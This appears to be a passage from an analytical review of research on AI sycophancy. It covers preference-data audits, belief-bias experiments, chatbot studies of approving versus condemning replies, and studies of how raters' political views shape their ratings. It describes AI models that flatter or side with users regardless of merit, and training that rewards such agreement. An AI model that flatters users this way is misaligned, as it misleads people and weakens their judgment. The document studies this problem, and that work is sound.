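It is fine for an assistant to agree that the Earth orbits the Sun and for a rater to reward that agreement, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues sorted users' claims before counting agreement. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. That left 41,783 graded examples: 18,060 from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 10,964 from Community Alignment. Raters in Community Alignment chose one answer out of four, so each choice yields three pairs, pairing the chosen answer with each of the other three.

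The grader was a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It first gave each claim one of seven validity labels, then rated each answer's agreeability on a seven-point scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation), with neutral answers in the middle. The margin is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, minus the share in which it scored lower.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin |
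|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The formulas depend only on pairs where the answers differ, so including ties makes the margins look smaller than they would in the formulas. Without ties, the more agreeable answer wins 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. The 59% is close to the 60% preference that turned an even split into 88% agreement at strength 5. The comparison is loose, though, because that calculation assumed each answer either agrees or disagrees, while two answers here may be only one step apart on the scale.

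Some of the margin comes from raters' dislike of being wrongly corrected. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also had each answer marked for inappropriate agreement (failing to challenge a claim that needed correcting) and inappropriate pushback (disputing a sound claim). In Chatbot Arena, inappropriate agreement appeared only in the preferred answer 2.0 points more often than it appeared only in the other answer, while inappropriate pushback appeared only in the preferred answer 4.1 points less often. In HH-RLHF, the differences were 2.3 points more often and 2.5 points less often. Raters are right to mark an assistant down for disputing a sound claim, but these choices raise the margin just as flattery would.

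### Moral claims

Two of the seven validity labels matter most for moral questions. A contested claim has evidence on both sides, and experts or reasonable people disagree about it, as with the paper's example that remote work is more productive. A religious or value-based claim rests on faith, values or a moral framework, so it should not be judged by evidence. The other five labels are valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported and unverifiable. The unverifiable label covers personal experiences, such as a boss shouting.

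Bhattacharjee and colleagues also recorded what the claims were about. The table gives the margins for some of the combinations.

| Claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

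The researchers conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate, which counts against the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. The factual rows support this conclusion, but the moral rows support it less well. In HH-RLHF, raters favoured agreement with contested moral claims about as much as agreement with true factual ones, and in Chatbot Arena they favoured it more. In writing their own test prompts, the researchers specified that a contested claim calls for a balanced presentation of the perspectives. By that standard, a margin of nearly 20 points in favour of the more agreeable answer is hard to call appropriate.

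The bottom row is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. The typical example contains two or more claims, and the audit appears to label each example by its worst claim while recording every subject it raises. An example in which a user says that abortion is wrong and misquotes a medical statistic could therefore count as "invalid, moral", although only the statistic is false. The moral category also covers judgments about other people as well as public controversies. One of the paper's illustrations is a tenant who plans to ruin a landlord's ratings using several fake accounts.

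Sample size is another problem. Moral or interpersonal content appears in about 2,300 of the graded examples from HH-RLHF, a similar number from Chatbot Arena and 3,300 from Community Alignment, before the examples are divided by validity. The paper reports that each combination in the table contains more than 100 pairs, but gives no error ranges. With 101 pairs, half of them tied, the margin would be uncertain by about 14 points either way. The +23.4 in Chatbot Arena would still be distinguishable from zero, but the +3.4 and −2.3 might not be.

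A bare statement that abortion is wrong might well be labeled value-based instead of contested. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report only one margin for value-based moral claims, from the American raters in Community Alignment. It is −0.7, based on 138 pairs, or about 46 choices among four answers, and the uncertainty is at least 10 points either way. The audit therefore provides almost no information about the kind of claim that evidence can do least to settle.

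### Why the datasets differ

Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the way each dataset was collected explains much of the contrast. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote in an open contest between models and may simply choose the answer they like. Crowdworkers for HH-RLHF play the part of the user. Raters for Community Alignment, a dataset built to study differences in values, may weigh the answers with those values in mind. On this view, the margin depends on who the raters are, which examples they see and what they are told to judge, as well as on the answers themselves.

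Raters' preference for agreement also varied with how open the user seemed to disagreement. The grader recorded openness as low when the user was defensive, wanted validation or treated the matter as settled. On contested claims of all kinds, the margin in Chatbot Arena was +18.8 when openness was low and +6.0 when it was medium. In HH-RLHF, the margins were +19.5 and +11.7. Community Alignment showed the reverse, with +6.2 at low openness and +11.6 at medium. Chatbot Arena also had the largest share of users with low openness, which would raise its overall margin even if its voters judged each kind of message as other raters do.

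The stakes of a mistaken agreement had no consistent effect. In Chatbot Arena, the margin rose from 7.8 for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Crowdworkers playing a user may have become more careful when bad advice could do harm, while real users may have become more attached to their plans, but the audit cannot test this.

Chatbot Arena usually pairs different models, so the more agreeable answer may also come from the better model, and voters may choose it for its quality. The margin is not adjusted for length, style or accuracy. The regression by Sharma and colleagues adjusts for such features but treats all kinds of agreement as one category. Neither group ran that regression separately on contested moral claims, which would combine the strengths of both designs.

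### How reliable the AI graders are

Language models supplied the labels in all of these audits. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked their grader against human judgments more thoroughly than most. Three of the authors judged 299 answers for inappropriate agreement, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 92% of them. In all 24 mismatches, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement and most of the human judges did not. On 99 further examples, the grader matched an expert panel's agreed verdict 93% of the time.

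Those tests concern verdicts on single answers, but the margin depends on which of two answers is more agreeable. The researchers compared three AI graders' verdicts on that question for 14,201 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Any two graders gave the same verdict (first answer, second answer or tie) only 54% to 61% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree, was between 0.29 and 0.41.

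If the graders' mistakes are unrelated to which answer the rater chose, they pull the margin toward zero, and the real preference is stronger than the measured one. The overall margin was positive with every grader in every dataset, but its size varied by grader. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which graded a smaller set of pairs, produced +10.2 for Chatbot Arena and +7.1 for HH-RLHF, reversing their order, and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced +9.2 for both. The order of those two datasets is therefore poor evidence for or against an effect of author-coupling. The paper reports no moral margins from the other graders.

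The validity labels carry a different risk, because Gemini assigned them and deciding whether a moral claim is invalid or merely contested can itself be a moral judgment. If Gemini is biased towards one side, it may label the other side's claims invalid more often. A rater who favours an answer that agrees with such a claim would then appear to reward error, when she only holds a different moral view from the one the label reflects.

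### From the data to a trained model

Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that an audit of labels does not establish what a model would learn from them, and the training runs in the same paper used scores from AI judges instead of these human choices. They also point out that if a dataset contains many valid claims, raters may favour agreement for good reasons, but a model may still learn more generally that agreeing with users earns reward.

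That possibility matters for moral questions because they make up only a small part of the data. About 92% of the graded examples from HH-RLHF contain a factual claim, and only 13% contain a moral or interpersonal one. A reward model could learn to favour agreement from examples where users were right about chemistry, and then favour agreement with users who oppose abortion, even if no rater had favoured their own side of a moral dispute. It could also learn to distinguish the two cases. The researchers recommend rebalancing the data by type of claim before training, but this would reduce the risk only if the validity labels are sound.

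### Whose view the answer matched

The audits compare each answer with what the user said, not with what the rater believed. In Chatbot Arena these are usually the same because voters write their own prompts, although some will enter opinions they don't hold to see how the models react. The large margins on moral questions there could therefore come from shared views or from courtesy.

A crowdworker playing the user in HH-RLHF may pick the answer that opposes abortion because the imagined user opposes it, whatever she thinks herself.

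If raters and users lean the same way, the margin could also be positive even if no one favours agreement with the user. In the earlier example with independent raters, answers matching the user's view won 55% of comparisons, a margin of nearly 10 points, which is about the size of the overall margin in HH-RLHF. Splitting the margin by the user's side of a dispute would expose such a slant, but none of these audits does this. Determining whether a rater chose an answer because it matched her own view or out of courtesy to the user would also require a record of what she believes.

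## Experiments on how people judge answers they agree with

An audit can show that people chose the answer that agreed with them more, but not that agreement was the reason. An experiment can test this more directly by changing which side an answer takes and keeping everything else the same. Psychologists ran such experiments with short arguments decades before it was possible to run them with chatbots.

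### Belief bias in the laboratory

In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave students at Plymouth Polytechnic short arguments and asked whether a conclusion followed. Most of the arguments were set in passages that read like news articles, and the researchers told the students to assume everything in the passage was true.

One passage about smoking had two premises: no addictive things are cheap, and some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. The premises do not imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although this is obviously true. By rearranging the terms, the researchers produced valid and invalid arguments for both believable and unbelievable conclusions. The table gives the percentage of students who accepted each kind of argument.

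| Experiment | Students | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 | 64 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 | 32 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted 92% of the believable conclusions, whether or not they followed from the premises. Across the three experiments, students accepted believable conclusions more often than unbelievable ones, by 24 to 46 percentage points when the argument was valid and by 53 to 84 points when it was invalid.

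*The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, describes two main explanations for this pattern. One is selective scrutiny, in which people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. The other is that people misunderstand logical necessity, so they may accept a conclusion that the premises allow but don't require. If selective scrutiny is right, a rater who opposes abortion will look for flaws in an answer that defends abortion rights but not in the answer she agrees with. Evans and colleagues point to a 1979 finding by Lord, Ross and Lepper that people take research at face value when it supports their beliefs and criticise its methods when it doesn't.

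Stricter instructions did not eliminate belief bias. In the third experiment, the researchers told students to say yes if and only if the conclusion followed, and repeated the rule at the end. Two-thirds of the responses to invalid but believable arguments were still yes. This suggests that better guidelines for annotators may not be enough to remove the bias.

Asking people for their reasons may not help either. In the second experiment, among students who had to explain their judgment of a valid but unbelievable conclusion, 24 of the 29 who accepted it cited both premises, compared with only 1 of the 19 who rejected it. Students who rejected it were more likely to mention irrelevant information, and Evans and colleagues could not settle whether such remarks described the students' reasoning or justified an answer they had already reached.

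The bias also did not seem to be limited to particular people. Each student in the third experiment judged two valid but unbelievable arguments. Of the 16 who accepted the first type, 9 also accepted the other, as did 8 of the 16 who rejected the first. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a developer could not solve the problem by screening out a few biased raters.

These experiments had no neutral conclusions, so they cannot show whether belief raises acceptance or disbelief lowers it. *Necessity, possibility and belief* added abstract and neutral conclusions for comparison. People had a marked tendency to reject unbelievable conclusions and accepted believable ones somewhat more often. If raters of AI answers behave the same way, a good part of their bias comes from marking down answers they disagree with rather than marking up answers they agree with.

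### When it is reasonable to discount an argument

A rater may reasonably distrust an argument because its conclusion seems implausible, and a small calculation shows roughly how much. Suppose half the arguments she reads are sound, meaning they are valid and have true premises. Sound arguments always reach true conclusions, and suppose unsound ones do half the time. She then reads an argument whose flaws, if any, she can't detect.

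If everything else a rater knows favours the conclusion by nine to one, she should put the chance that the argument is sound at 64%. If it counts against the conclusion by nine to one, she should put the chance at 17%. Two raters with opposite views could therefore read the same answer about abortion, reason correctly, and disagree widely about how likely its argument is to be sound.

Considering whether a conclusion is plausible is easier to justify for raters than for the students in Plymouth. The students had to take the premises as given and judge whether the conclusion followed. A student who found the conclusion about cigarettes absurd could have attributed that to a false premise and still accepted the logic. Raters of AI answers usually face a vaguer question, such as which answer is better, and it is fair for them to consider the conclusion's plausibility when answering it.

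To separate belief bias from rational discounting, an experiment must vary the quality of an argument independently of its conclusion. Researchers could write two answers about abortion with the same structure, one for each side, then make a copy of each with one invalid step. Opponents and supporters of abortion rights would first say how confident they are in their own view. They would then rate each answer overall and separately judge whether each step follows from the one before.

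On the rational account, a rater may give the opposing answer a lower overall score, especially if she is confident in her own view. But her view of abortion should have little effect on her judgment of whether step three follows from step two, especially when the step is easy to check. Belief bias predicts that her view will affect this judgment, and that she will miss the planted error more often when it supports her side.

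Even a rater who misses the error could be using limited time sensibly, since a surprising conclusion deserves more checking than an expected one. The experiment should therefore also pay people for finding errors on both sides and give them enough time to look. If the asymmetry remained, rational discounting would be a poor explanation. None of the experiments with AI answers described below has this design.

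How a developer should respond depends on which account is right. Training raters to check arguments might reduce belief bias, but a rater who discounted an argument rationally has no mistake to correct.

### Chatbots that approve or condemn

The clearest evidence that people prefer a chatbot that sides with them comes from the three experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, people imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts about a personal dispute. The Reddit community had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but OpenAI's model GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants read either GPT-4o's original reply or a second version, also written by GPT-4o, that kept the original's style but followed the community's arguments and reached the opposite verdict.

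In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of chat. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable.

The approving replies scored higher on every measure. The table gives their advantage in points, on scales of 1 to 7 for quality and reuse and 0 to 7 for trust.

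| Experiment | People | Quality of answer | Trust in ability | Trust in integrity | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying tone | 804 | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.61 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, varying stated source | 801 | +0.90 | +0.68 | +0.68 | +0.96 |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +0.43 | +0.45 | +0.61 |

The width of the confidence interval implies that the quality difference in the live chat was about a third of a standard deviation. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the approving chatbot would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the condemning one about 59% of the time. The more agreeable answer won equally often in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties. The match may be a coincidence, since no participant in the experiment rated both chatbots, but it suggests that a preference as large as the audits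 found is plausible.

In the second experiment, participants rated the same reply higher when they were told it came from a person rather than an AI, but sycophancy affected their judgments of the dispute just as much in both cases. Friendly wording made no detectable difference to those judgments either. An approving reply did more to convince participants that they were in the right when they thought the adviser was more objective.

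The 2025 version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that participants mentioned objectivity about as often when they described the approving chatbot as when they described the condemning one. Some called the approving one fair or free from bias. A developer who asked these people to ignore their own interests and choose the more objective answer might well collect the same ratings.

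The approving replies, which people rated higher, also made them less willing to mend the quarrel. Their willingness to apologise or put things right was 28% and 21% lower in the imagined disputes, and 10% lower in the live chat, than that of people who got a disapproving reply. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, against 50% of those who had read an approving one. Whether this counts as harm depends on who was in the wrong. The Reddit verdicts give some reason to think that the writers in the imagined disputes were in the wrong, but nobody had judged the real conflicts.

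The experiments lacked a neutral condition, as the researchers acknowledge, so the table can't show whether people liked being told they were right or disliked being told they were wrong. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as tacit approval.

### Political answers

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) assigned 83 people to discuss politics with a chatbot that reinforced their opinion, opposed it or gave a balanced view. Average trust was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the reinforcing one and 4.56 for the opposing one. People trusted the opposing chatbot significantly less than either of the others. The difference between the balanced and reinforcing chatbots is too small to mean much with fewer than thirty people in each group, but it gives no sign that people trusted the reinforcing chatbot more.

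People who talked to the opposing chatbot often praised its reasoning but trusted it less than other participants trusted theirs. A few found it pushy. The chatbot did not always gain trust by giving way, either, and one participant called it unreliable because "it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once". Someone who sees an assistant change sides may trust it less than someone who has only seen it agree.

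Satisfaction also depends on the speaker's apparent political party. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discuss a political issue of their choice with a chatbot. The researchers independently varied whether the chatbot presented itself as a member of the participant's party and whether it agreed with the participant's position. Participants were less satisfied with conversations that defied expectations, in which a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them or one from the opposing party agreed. By objective measures, the quality of discussion in those conversations was as good or better.

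One of the two less satisfying combinations was an opponent who agreed, which doesn't fit well with the simple idea that people enjoy agreement. The results also suggest caution in using satisfaction to measure quality, because the surprising conversations made people feel less hostile to the other party relative to their own. Most of the effects had gone a month later, and people's positions on the issue barely moved in any condition.

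Many Democrats notice when a model leans left, which shows that people do not take every answer they agree with to be neutral. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 Americans, who compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models were biased toward Democratic views. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Perceived slant is not a measure of accuracy, since a true statement can sound partisan.

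Westwood and colleagues also told models to take a neutral stance. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), people then perceived the answers as more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. A neutral answer gives a Republican who thinks the usual answers lean left less to disagree with, but it doesn't take her side. A dislike of disagreement therefore explains the increased interest at least as well as a liking for agreement does.

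Political agreement matters less when people can check a claim. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans use chatbots to check political headlines. One chatbot drew on left-leaning news outlets and adopted a left-leaning perspective, and the other used right-leaning outlets and a right-leaning perspective. When a chatbot correctly identified a headline as false, people trusted the headline less whether or not they thought the chatbot shared their politics. For true headlines, a politically distant chatbot raised trust less than a politically close one, but only when the headline was also distant from the participant's politics.

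That experiment measured trust in the headline rather than in the chatbot, so it does not show that people rated the two chatbots equally. People accepted correction from a source on the other side, but they also followed the chatbots when the chatbots were wrong.

### A test of extra agreement

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people did not prefer a chatbot that supported them more than usual. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, drawn from a set of thirty. In one, the participant had three dollars and could send any part of it to a stranger. In others, participants invested money, estimated a tax bill or rated a policy that would raise both incomes and inflation.

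Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made the decision either straight away or after about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The only difference between the chatbots was that the sycophantic one had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the sycophantic one.

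People rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment on five-point scales. About 65% of the time, people wanted to keep the same chatbot for a later conversation. Extra sycophancy reduced that by 1.5 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance. These effects are small compared with those of using the newer model GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o, which raised usefulness by 0.18 points and the rate of wanting to keep the chatbot by more than 5 percentage points. The safest conclusion is that extra agreement did not improve people's ratings of the chatbot or make them more likely to keep it.

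Conlon and Schwardmann compared the average choices of people who had leaned opposite ways. After a conversation with the ordinary chatbot, the two groups were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a conversation. The more sycophantic chatbot made no significant difference. Of 249 researchers who predicted the effect of a sycophantic chatbot, 82% expected it to push the groups apart.

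This is probably because even a biased adviser mentions things people have overlooked. Someone who leans toward keeping the three dollars has already thought of reasons to keep them, so one reason to share may influence them more than two further reasons not to. On tasks with a correct answer, people also made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary chatbot. The effect on choices did not differ significantly between moral tasks and the rest.

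The more sycophantic chatbot made participants more certain of their decisions than the ordinary chatbot did, though it did less to reduce their errors. That would worry a developer who relies on people's impressions. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how this can happen to someone who reasons well. A person who treats selected, confirming evidence as ordinary evidence will grow more certain of a false hypothesis without getting closer to the truth, so her feeling of having learned something is a poor guide to whether she has.

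Political attitudes seem easier to make more extreme than the choices in these tasks. Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments in which people discussed polarised political issues with chatbots, and the last two had more than a thousand participants each. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that conversations with sycophantic chatbots made participants' attitudes more extreme. But Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no effect in the same research.

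Party loyalty can also limit a model's influence. In an experiment reported in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), voters were persuaded less when a model argued against their own party. This suggests they discounted its arguments, though it doesn't show whether doing so was rational.

### Why the results differ

The results seem to conflict mostly because the experiments compared different things. The experiments on personal disputes compared approval with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared strong support with mild support. Both results would follow if people dislike being opposed but care little about how enthusiastically a chatbot takes their side. The trust scores for balanced, reinforcing and opposing chatbots roughly fit this pattern, as do the results of the syllogism experiments with neutral conclusions.

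Training on a preference that levels off can still remove most disagreement. Suppose the base model disagrees with the user, mildly agrees and gushes equally often, and raters' choices give disagreement a score of 0, mild agreement 0.40 and gushing 0.35. At strength 5, the reweighting formula reduces disagreement from 33% to 7% of answers, while mild agreement rises to 52% and gushing to 41%. The assistant now sides with the user in 93% of answers, although raters did not want more flattery than mild agreement provided.

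The kind of question probably matters too. Conlon and Schwardmann class eight of their thirty tasks as moral, including the one about sharing three dollars and another about redistributing a prize. Participants might have formed their leanings on these tasks only a minute earlier, and nobody had accused them of anything. Someone who has quarrelled with a relative, or has opposed abortion for twenty years, has more to lose by hearing that she is wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity or ego is involved. They pool the ratings of usefulness and enjoyment across all thirty tasks, so the ratings do not show whether people wanted more agreement on the moral ones. But participants were less keen to consult a chatbot about moral tasks than about others.

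Another possible explanation is the stakes. In 24 of the 30 tasks, participants' decisions could affect what they or someone else was paid, which gave them a reason to value information over comfort. In the experiments on personal disputes, participants' pay did not depend on whether the advice was good. Most preference data resembles the dispute experiments, since raters are rarely affected by the consequences of the answers they pick. Stakes are unlikely to be the full explanation, though, since they had no consistent effect in the audits.

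The evidence doesn't show that people want agreement most when the dispute is their own. People rated agreeing answers 0.64 and 0.90 points higher in quality when they imagined being the writer of a Reddit post, and 0.46 points higher when they discussed their own conflict. The comparison is loose, because the conversations about real conflicts took place with a live chatbot over eight rounds, while the written replies to the Reddit posts gave a verdict at once. Still, people preferred agreement even when they were only playing the part of the user, as crowdworkers for HH-RLHF did.

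In most of these experiments, people rated a reply that addressed them, or that they imagined addressed them. The results are therefore good evidence about author-coupled labelling, but much weaker evidence about independent raters, who judge answers to a stranger's prompt without pretending to be the stranger. Westwood and colleagues did have people compare answers side by side, but mainly asked which was more slanted, not which was better. Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers which answer was better, but the answers were about factual misconceptions.

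## Labels from raters whose views are recorded

To find out whether raters' views affect their labels, researchers have to ask raters about those views. Preference datasets rarely record them, and HH-RLHF does not even identify which crowdworker made which choice. Researchers who study offensive language began asking earlier, and a few newer datasets of rated AI answers also include some information about the raters.

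### Politics and toxicity labels

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 American crowdworkers how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts contained swearing, five were in African American English, and five expressed prejudice against Black people. The workers then answered questions about their politics and their attitudes to race, free speech and hate speech.

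Conservatives rated the anti-Black posts as less racist than liberals did (r = −0.44), and workers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs also rated them as less racist (r = −0.57). Scores on that scale account for about a third of the variation in workers' average ratings. The workers' own race predicted their ratings much less well. Black workers found these posts slightly more offensive than white workers did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found them.

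In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post, to mimic how developers usually build such datasets. People with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist, but this time Sap and colleagues report no such link for political leaning.

Part of the correlation probably comes from workers agreeing with the posts. A worker who agrees with a post is unlikely to be offended by it, and one of the five anti-Black posts in the first study played down racism against Black people, which is close to what the scale of racist beliefs measures. But conservatives and people with more racist beliefs also rated the posts in African American English as more toxic, and those posts were about things like trainers and home studios, with no political position for a worker to agree or disagree with.

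Labelling toxicity is also a different task from choosing between two arguments, since a worker can find a post harmless without thinking it is right. The same caution applies to *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people rated how harmful prompts to an AI were. The raters' demographic and psychological traits predicted their ratings, often in combination. These correlations show that labels depend on who supplies them, but they don't show that raters favoured conclusions they believed.

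### What PRISM and Community Alignment record

PRISM is closer to ordinary preference data. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples that roughly match the British and American censuses. Participants gave their age, religion, ethnicity and other details, described their values in their own words, and said which qualities mattered to them in an assistant.

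Each participant then held six conversations. Two could be about anything, two had to be about something important to the participant or their values, and two had to be about something that people in their community, culture or country would disagree on. Up to four language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. Participants were more likely to bring up abortion, gender or the Israel–Palestine conflict when they had to choose a controversial topic.

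People from different places ranked the 21 models differently. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among Africans. Rankings also varied by subject. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversies but not in the open ones. However, models differ in style as well as opinion, and participants marked down answers that refused to engage. Rankings also varied a lot between samples of only 100 people. A change in rank is therefore weak evidence about whether people were choosing the model that shared their views.

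In one group of nearly identical prompts, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences still differed when the question was the same, but fourteen people are too few to tell whether faith explained the difference. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that PRISM also does not record participants' positions on particular issues. PRISM's labelling is author-coupled, since participants wrote their own prompts.

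Community Alignment has more raters. In it, 3,603 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons. Its designers first commissioned a survey of 15,000 people in the same countries. Each respondent saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and chose among four answers to each. Two answers expressed opposite values, such as traditional and secular ones. The third was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama model.

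Choices varied widely within every country, but the pattern was similar across countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* suggests that the pattern was similar because the prompts were not political. The value dimensions came from a survey that asked people directly about God, abortion and national pride, and countries do differ on those questions. A rater's nationality may therefore help predict how she would judge an answer on abortion, even if it barely helps predict whether she would choose a traditional or a secular answer to an everyday request. How often people picked the default answer did differ by country, from 35% of the time in India to 61% in the United States.

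The survey's measure of people's values came from the answers they chose, so it cannot be used to test whether values they already held predicted those choices. Community Alignment has no political prompts, according to Stray and colleagues, which limits what its small margin in favour of agreement can show about politics.

### The same answers rated by both sides

Stray and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether a rater's opinion predicts her rating. They assigned each of 7,434 Americans four of twenty political issues, including abortion and gun control. For each issue, participants first answered a standard survey question about their own position. They then read one AI answer to a prompt adapted from a Reddit post and rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". They did not know which model had written the answer or what instructions it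 had followed.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote three of the answers to each prompt. Two argued for opposite sides, and the third gave a short paragraph to both. The table shows average approval across all twenty issues, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Raters on the conservative side | Raters on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

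Both sides read the same texts, so the quality of the answers can't explain why their ratings reversed. General distrust of AI can't either, because it would lower a person's ratings of both one-sided answers. The difference of about 0.27 is slightly more than one step on the participants' five-point scale and is the same size for both sides. Stray and colleagues sorted people by their position on each issue instead of by party, and many participants held a mixture of liberal and conservative positions.

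Raters disliked opposition more than they liked agreement, as in the experiments with approving and opposing chatbots. An answer from the rater's own side scored 0.06 higher than the balanced answer, and one from the other side scored 0.21 lower. Raters also did not seem to notice much unfairness in answers that took their side. Their agreement that an answer was fair differed by 2% or less on average between balanced answers and one-sided answers in their favour.

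Participants rated single answers rather than choosing between two, so the effect on preference data has to be estimated. If individual ratings vary independently around these averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, a rater choosing between the two one-sided answers would pick her own side's about 74% of the time. That is not far from the 80% in the earlier example of independent raters.

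When the choices include a balanced answer, a one-sided answer gets higher average approval than the balanced one only if more than about 78% of the raters are on its side. In a pool that splits 70–30, the balanced answer therefore gets the highest approval, whereas a choice between only the two one-sided answers would reward the majority's view.

The averages hide large drops in approval for balanced answers on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for a balanced answer than for one that made their own side's case. On shifting police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute such large drops to people who object to any mention of the other side's case. One participant wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" about a balanced answer on school vouchers.

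These participants judged answers to a stranger's prompt, so the study is good evidence that independent raters' opinions affect their ratings. It is weaker evidence of belief bias, because "I approve of this AI response" can mean "I agree with it", and rating opposing answers lower may be partly rational. Stating a position just before reading the answer may also have made people more partisan than usual.

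The study could also help to distinguish raters' preference for answers that share their views from their preference for courtesy to the user. Its prompts range from strongly for a policy to strongly against it, and the researchers have released the data. Suppose supporters of abortion rights rate an answer that opposes abortion. If they want the assistant to be courteous, they should rate the answer higher when the user opposes abortion than when the user supports it. If only their own views matter, the user's view should make no difference.

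### Ratings that express no settled view

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings do not reflect a genuine preference. They draw on a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Researchers call these responses non-attitudes. In other cases people have a preference, but they form it on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so changing the wording can change the answer.

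PRISM contains some accidental tests of this, because a few participants rated exactly the same exchange with the same model more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

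We can learn little about moral questions from the greeting. Most inconsistent ratings of value-laden exchanges were preferences formed on the spot, which suggests that people had relevant concerns but weighed them differently each time. PRISM's design may also explain some of the variation. Participants could not see the numbers on the slider, and they rated each answer alongside others, so the same answer may have looked better next to worse ones.

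For harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues used *PluriHarms*, in which 100 people rated prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts asked for essentially the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

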